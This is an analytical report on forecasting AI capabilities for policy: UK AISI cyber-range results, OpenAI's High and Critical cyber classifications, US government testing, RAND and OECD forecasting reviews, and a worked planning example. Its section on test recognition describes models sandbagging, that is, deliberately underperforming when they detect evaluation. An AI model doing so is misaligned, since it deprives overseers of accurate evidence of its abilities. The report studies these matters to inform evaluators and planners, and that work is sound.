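The 4.7-month estimate did not depend on any single model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. The shortage of long tasks is a greater weakness. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI's test would therefore be least informative at the eight-hour threshold in the earlier example.

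AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend but less suitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a determined attacker could pay for more tokens.

AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, to test longer chains of actions. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. An evaluator who tested only newly named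 models would have missed this improvement.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI wrote that it could not tell from its evidence how the pace of progress would change, when AI would reach any particular capability threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems. AISI was more cautious than the Five Eyes agencies, which warned of "months".

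AISI intended its next test to remain unsolved for much longer. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

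The newer model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The cursdeguvernare.ro article *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, and that progress was still faster than AISI expected.

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the model's true success rate in this set-up is probably at least 78%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. How far the result applies elsewhere is much less certain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: no security staff were watching the network, some protections were off, and the systems lacked the latest updates. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration mistake gave the models more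 access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials.

AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is true of the models' ability on this network, because better equipment or a larger budget could only have helped, but not of attacks on real organisations, where a security team might have stopped the models early.

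### A jump or a steady climb

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. No model scored in between, so a warning level based on the success rate would have given no advance warning. AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow.

*The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the performance of recent frontier models reflects long-term trends rather than a sudden jump in capability. As evidence, it cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year.

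The two accounts can both be true. An attack on a network takes many steps, like the 20-step calibration, so a steady rise in reliability per step can produce a sudden rise in complete successes. But the Forum's example concerns software repair. A good forecast for that benchmark does not show that hacking ability followed its own earlier trend, and AISI's measurements suggest that it did not.

Planners need a measure that rises before models can complete the whole task. On The Last Ones, AISI also records how many of the 32 steps a model completes, so evaluators get some warning even from a model that gets stuck at step 20. Testing on a network without a planted route is more realistic but less useful as an early warning, because partial progress is harder to measure without a fixed list of steps.

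### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach the High level in cyber operations. It reported that scores on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes the safeguards the company was preparing, including monitoring and tests by outside specialists. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, making it the first model the company had launched at that level for cyber operations.

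On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use, including in training and testing. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, making it the first OpenAI model at that level.

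The first warning came about two months before the High threshold was reached, and the second came less than four weeks before the Critical threshold. Neither warning left enough time for an organisation that needs a year to replace its old computers.

OpenAI's explanation of the September decision is also slightly looser than the threshold. The threshold refers to finding and exploiting flaws "without human intervention", while OpenAI said that Astra could do so with the right tools and access, and without a person guiding each step. A model that needs a person to set up its tools might fit OpenAI's description but not the threshold. The Zero Energy results support the classification, since the models found their own way through a hardened network after being given a goal. However, AISI tested them in a simulation, and the threshold's first alternative concerns real systems.

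### Acting on "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's August decision was a *precautionary classification*, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the evidence is not good enough to show that it has not. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required for models above the biological threshold. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model was above the threshold, though it had not established that it was.

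A precautionary rule requires safeguards unless tests can rule out that a model is dangerous. Delays and gaps in testing then keep the safeguards in place, whereas under a rule that requires proof of danger, they make release without safeguards more likely. The precautionary rule makes sense when missing a dangerous model would do much more harm than applying safeguards to a harmless one. It also reduces the incentive to run weak tests, because a weak test cannot rule out danger.

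Under this rule, stricter safeguards may block legitimate users, such as a hospital's own security staff. A developer may also end up applying them to every new model, because it can never be completely sure that a model lacks the ability in question. A useful policy therefore has to define what evidence would be enough to rule the ability out.

Precautionary classifications are also hard to use as data. The seven months from High to Critical are a poor measure of how fast cyber capability grew, because OpenAI's February decision was a precaution and its September decision was a positive finding. The two precautionary decisions, in February and August, were about six months apart. Both intervals depend on when OpenAI had a new model ready to test, and a forecaster cannot use either to determine when a model first acquired the ability.

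### When a model recognises the test

A reassuring test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may recognise a test and still do its best, but an evaluator who sees only a low score may not be able to tell whether the model sandbagged.

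Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before a test there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and never reports it in a model that lacks it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) = 4%.

Now suppose that a third of the models with the ability would recognise the test and hide it. The test then misses 40% of them instead of 10%, and the same result leaves a chance of

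(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) = 15%.

A developer that requires the chance to be below 5% could release the model in the first case but not in the second, even though the model's score is the same in both.

The possibility of sandbagging is no reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, because a well-checked success is still good evidence of an ability. If another model failed, though, it might have been deliberately underperforming.

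Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, or train the model further on the task to draw out what it can do. They can also check for oddly uneven results, such as a model failing easy dangerous tasks but completing harder harmless ones that need the same skills. Each method catches some cases, but none has a known detection rate for future models. The one-third in the example therefore remains a guess, and that uncertainty is a further reason for a precautionary rule.

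### What governments can see before release

Companies choose their own tests and interpret their own results, which is one reason for governments to monitor capability too. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

The order includes a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test questions and allows the tests to draw on what intelligence agencies know about real attacks. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency has moved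 it. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The other is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". This period may end well before the public release. The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get early access.

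The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and the section on frontier models does not let the government stop a release over a poor test result. Another part of the order tells officials to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Crossing the threshold for designation therefore leads mainly to earlier government access and wider use in defence, whereas crossing a threshold in the companies' frameworks leads to stronger safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order aims both to accelerate innovation and to improve security.

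Thirty days is enough time to run a test but not to develop one. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the slower of the two models that succeeded at it took a median of 42.6 hours per run. A government therefore has to build its hardest tests before it knows what the next model can do, and those tests may soon become too easy. Both models succeeded at Zero Energy the first time it was used.

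Governments also publish results from their own tests of models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) presented joint British and American results for a Chinese model, including its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Such tests are useful for models whose developers would never join the American framework. Once a model can be downloaded, though, a test can only inform defenders.

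The British response to Zero Energy also included advice for defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped AISI review the network's security, and on the day of the results it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he still asked organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Engadget adds that the NCSC advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

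## Which forecasting approach suits decisions under this uncertainty

An organisation that needs two years to replace its old computers has to act on a forecast of what models will be able to do, because conclusive test results will come too late. Forecasters can give it a single date, a probability distribution, a set of scenarios, or a forecast conditional on a trigger. Each helps with some decisions but is almost useless for others.

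### What each kind of forecast is good for

A single date works best when many organisations have to coordinate. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The chip industry then based its shared plans on it, and companies' efforts to keep up helped make the forecast true. A defence ministry has no such influence over when a dangerous capability arrives. If it plans only for arrival in 2031, it has no plan for arrival in 2028 and no way to decide how much such a plan would be worth.

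A probability distribution gives the chance that a capability will arrive by each of many dates, for example 10% by the end of 2027 and 35% by the end of 2029. A planner can use it to weigh the cost of a measure against the harm it would probably prevent, and to compare AI-assisted attacks with unrelated dangers such as floods. But its value depends on the forecaster's calibration, which nobody can yet check for forecasts about the 2040s.

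Scenarios describe in detail several ways events might go. Planners use them to find where a plan fails, and can include developments that nobody knows how to quantify. But planners can't tell from a scenario how much to spend on preparing for it.

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if another event happens first or the organisation takes a particular action. Adding a trigger also helps planners decide when to act. But the forecaster has to choose the right conditions in advance, and nobody can score a forecast whose condition never occurs.

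### How RAND made its 2026 review

The most thorough comparison of these methods is the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, and language models wrote most of its text. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.5, write drafts from outlines. Over dozens of rounds, the researchers corrected wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, references to nonexistent papers, outdated facts and claims that were stronger than their sources supported. Each of the four authors then checked every reference.

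The review reports no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but it acknowledges that different models may share blind spots. Shared blind spots matter more than usual here because the companies that made the three models also make some of the predictions under review. The review is also not systematic and draws only on public material. It contains no new data, so its value lies in arguments that readers can check.

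Its main finding is that forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier in surveys, on prediction platforms and in models based on computing power. The researchers rate the robustness of this shift, and of trends in computing power and investment, as high. They rate the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as low. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date.

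The high rating for investment seems generous. The researchers themselves point out that the companies investing most also make some of the boldest predictions, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival.

Few people have tested the models that produce forecast dates. *Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power that a comparison with the human brain suggests they need. Its median estimate was about 2050. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more, and modest changes to such assumptions can move the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic attempt to replicate *Biological Anchors*.

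They also describe a conflict of interest behind FrontierMath, a widely used benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. That announcement raised many people's forecasts for 2025.

Better data would not end all the disagreement, because experts who look at the same evidence differ on three underlying questions:

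- whether larger versions of today's models will be enough for human-level AI
- how quickly businesses and governments will put such systems to use
- how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself

People who think that current methods are enough and that economic change will follow quickly tend to expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think it needs new methods give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. A third group may expect capable machines soon but no economic transformation before the 2040s. Separating these positions is more useful to a planner than averaging their dates, because each depends on something observable, such as whether the next much larger models do well on unfamiliar problems.

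### RAND's advice, and a tension in it

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, three of them about using forecasts. Planners should use forecasts to build scenarios, just as they prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They should also link forecasts to choices, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. And they should agree in advance on what would make them reassess. The review's examples are an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

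The other five recommendations are meant to improve the forecasts. The researchers want people from more disciplines to take part, outsiders to look for flaws in the influential forecasting models, and independent bodies to keep producing new tests. They recommend tracking several indicators frequently, since annual assessments would be too slow if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. They also ask AI companies to measure how much of their own research AI is doing, which outsiders can only guess.

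A later chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. Models have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each milestone meant. The warning is consistent with the earlier advice if a trigger obliges officials to reconsider a plan but leaves them free to decide what to do. A trigger that obliges nobody to do anything will probably have as little effect on policy as those milestones did. A sensible compromise is to fix in advance who must meet, how soon, and which cheap measures begin at once, and to leave the expensive decisions to the meeting.

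The review also shows how quickly a list of indicators goes out of date. In early 2026, its table described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. In April, Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing for powerful AI to arrive early. If it comes in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe, whereas if it comes in 2050, early preparation will at least have produced skilled staff and good tests. However, money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Premature regulation can also favour large companies, hamper defensive tools and discourage research, and nobody will be able to measure how much research was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument that preparing too late is worse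 than preparing too early can justify almost any precaution.

One approach is to begin with measures that are useful in every scenario, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol reached a similar conclusion. They called such measures "no-regrets" actions and broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This makes sense for planning because plans are cheap and easy to revise. But uncertainty does not justify making every expensive purchase early, because waiting a year would sometimes show that the purchase was unnecessary. Some decisions will still depend on when the danger arrives, such as whether to replace a ministry's old computers, which even a good testing team cannot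 make unnecessary.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

RAND's review mostly assumes that AI will keep improving, and does not develop a scenario of stagnation in detail. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, published a set of scenarios that includes one. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, combined published research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, using evidence up to October 2025. They describe four paths:

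- **Progress stalls.** Models in 2030 are much like those of 2025. They do many tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed instructions and still make things up. The historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** Models do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people review the important decisions. The parallel is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.
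- **Progress continues.** Models do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. People set the goals and limits, and models still have trouble learning new things on the job.
- **Progress accelerates.** Models match or surpass people at most or all mental tasks and can revise their own broad plans. Robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

The researchers also vary the mix of abilities. In one variant of continued progress, AI remains "digital only". A planner worried about network attacks would find this variant almost as serious as the main scenario, while one worried about laboratory work might not.

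The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. It says only that the evidence cannot rule any of the scenarios out, which does not make them equally likely. It gives some reason to doubt a complete stall, since even disappointing returns from larger models would probably bring some improvement. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar exercise with five scenarios, goes further and states that capabilities will continue to increase.

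Hobbs and colleagues give the length of task that models would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030 on each of the first two paths. For software tasks, that length is four hours if progress stalls, double the level when they were writing, and two days if progress slows. For using a computer to reach a specific goal, it is three minutes if progress stalls and three hours if it slows, a sixtyfold difference between scenarios that sound fairly similar.

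The paper came out on 3 February 2026. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose software horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, three times the paper's figure for a scenario in which progress stalls until 2030. The change in METR's test explains only part of that gap. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than in that scenario. A planner who kept the original figure would be preparing for models weaker than some that already exist, so scenarios need new starting values whenever more capable models appear.

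### What exercises add

RAND uses its "Day After AGI" exercises to explore what officials would do in a given scenario, which a written scenario alone doesn't reveal. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create. The virus causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

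The participants disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their advice depended on these views and on their judgements about what would deter an attacker or escalate the crisis, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

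Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from exercises in 2024, in which recommendations varied widely with how participants defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had. Exercises can identify such judgements for forecasters and researchers to work on. For example, controlled trials that measure uplift can help to show whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats.

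An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is. The virus release happened in all ten exercises because the designers wrote it into the story. The participants also favored surveillance just after being asked to imagine a pandemic, and an exercise about an attack on the power grid would probably have produced a different list. Surveillance is still a good candidate for early spending because it would also help with natural outbreaks.

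### A ministry with a two-year programme

The following example combines scenarios, probabilities and triggers. Its numbers are illustrative, except for one published estimate of how far open models trail closed ones.

A defence ministry runs its fuel and spare-parts depots on old software. It worries about openly downloadable models that can break into a network while a security team is defending it. GPT-6 Astra's success on the undefended Zero Energy network does not show that it could do this, and the model is not open. Replacing the software takes 24 months. If an open model with this ability appears before the new system is ready, the ministry will have to disconnect the depots and run deliveries by hand, which costs £15 million a month. If the new system is ready first, each month it is early costs £2 million, because the equipment ages and other projects have gone without the money.

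The planner assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to the threat arriving after 12, 30 and 72 months, respectively. The ministry could also pay an extra £150 million for a crash programme that finishes in 12 months. The table shows the cost of each option in millions of pounds, excluding the normal price of the software, which is the same in every case.

| Option | Threat after 12 months | After 30 months | After 72 months | Average, weighted by probability |
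|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme now | 150 | 186 | 270 | 204 |
| Normal programme now | 180 | 12 | 96 | 71 |
| Normal programme in a year | 360 | 90 | 72 | 139 |
| Normal programme once the threat has arrived | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Waiting for conclusive evidence is the most expensive option on average. A programme that starts when the threat arrives leaves the depots exposed for the full 24 months in every scenario.

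Reacting to the first sign from a leading company would also be too late. If open models are about seven months behind, the middle of CyberScoop's range, then in the 30-month scenario the best closed model first shows the ability in month 23. A programme started that month would finish in month 47, after 17 months of exposure costing £255 million. To avoid any exposure, the ministry has to start by month 6, when no model yet has the ability.

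The planner could not have ranked these options from the scenarios alone, since waiting a year is cheaper than starting now in the slowest scenario, where the threat takes 72 months. The planner also needs probabilities, but they can be rough. Waiting a year has the lower average cost only if the slowest scenario is more than 76% likely, or more than 88% likely if all the remaining probability is on the fastest.

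The crash programme shows what can go wrong with worst-case planning. A planner who looks only at the fastest, most dangerous scenario would choose it, because it saves £30 million there. In each of the other two scenarios it costs £174 million more than the normal programme, so it is worth the money only if the fastest scenario is more than 85% likely. Chorev and Predd's advice to prepare for hard cases makes sense for choosing which scenarios to include, but a planner who then ignores the easier ones can justify almost any expense.

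The ministry can start now, agree on an indicator for each scenario, and adjust the programme's pace over the next two years as results come in.

| Scenario | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Open models' results on hardened test networks | One completes a network as hard as Zero Energy | Disconnect the most exposed depots within weeks and replace their software first |
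| 30 months | The best closed models' results on test networks with live defenders | Two successes in ten runs | Keep to the 24-month schedule and protect its budget |
| 72 months | The same results over a year of new models | No success by month 12 | Spread the remaining work over four years |

The third trigger is the least reliable, because a model may fail a test it could pass if the testers don't draw out its full ability or if it recognises that it is being tested. The ministry should therefore keep the option of speeding up again.

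In this example, monitoring the third indicator is worth at most about £22 million to the ministry. If the indicator were perfect and the ministry could slow down at no extra cost, the new system would be ready 12 months early instead of 48 in the slowest scenario. That would save £72 million, and the scenario has a 30% chance of occurring. Real indicators are worth less, but several ministries could share the cost of one set of tests.

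### Probabilities of extinction

The ministry's probabilities are guesses, but new test results can correct them within a year or two. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction lack such evidence. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reissued with a new preface in 2026, examines how a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

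One way to estimate a risk is from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This partly works for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and writing it as a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement.

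They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts the release of open models burdens particular people and companies, and owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept. In their view, citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

The objection is a good reason not to put such a number into a cost calculation. The ministry could tolerate rough probabilities because its possible losses were limited. If all of humanity could be lost, even a probability of one in a million can outweigh every ordinary cost, and nobody can tell whether the probability is one in a million or one in a thousand. But the lack of a reliable number does not mean that the risk is small. A government can still act on what tests and incidents have shown, and cite that evidence to explain its decisions.

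Narayanan and Kapoor write in their preface that it is usually good to put numbers on forecasts. They add that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and considers its work extremely valuable. That panel asks about benchmark scores and other outcomes that people can later check. The institute's estimates of epidemic risk are almost impossible to score, but past outbreaks provide some basis for comparison.

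### AI systems as forecasters

Updating forecasts frequently used to be expensive because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a set of questions. By the second half of 2026, specialised AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, both on the ForecastBench test and in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind. A planner can now ask such a system every week whether an open model will complete a given test by June, which makes the high-frequency tracking that RAND recommends much more affordable.

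These systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but nobody has published a good measure of how much, and specialists at the institute thought they were still behind the best human forecasters.

A correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose the ministry asks how likely an attack is if it disconnects its depots. The right answer may be "very likely" even if disconnecting them doesn't cause attacks, because ministries tend to disconnect systems after a warning. The ministry needs to compare how likely an attack is with and without disconnecting the depots, given the same warning. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 such combinations, and an AI system can work through far more of them than a person can.

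The results are hard to check because history can't be rerun, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. Success in the game would be encouraging, though the real world is much less orderly.

AI forecasters, like human ones, are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, an estimate that soon looked much too low. Telling a system to assume rapid progress does not fix this, because it tends to raise all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies. For now, the ministry can reasonably use these systems to update the probabilities of its indicators. It should be more careful when it asks them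 what would happen if it changed its plan, and have people check the reasoning before it moves any money.
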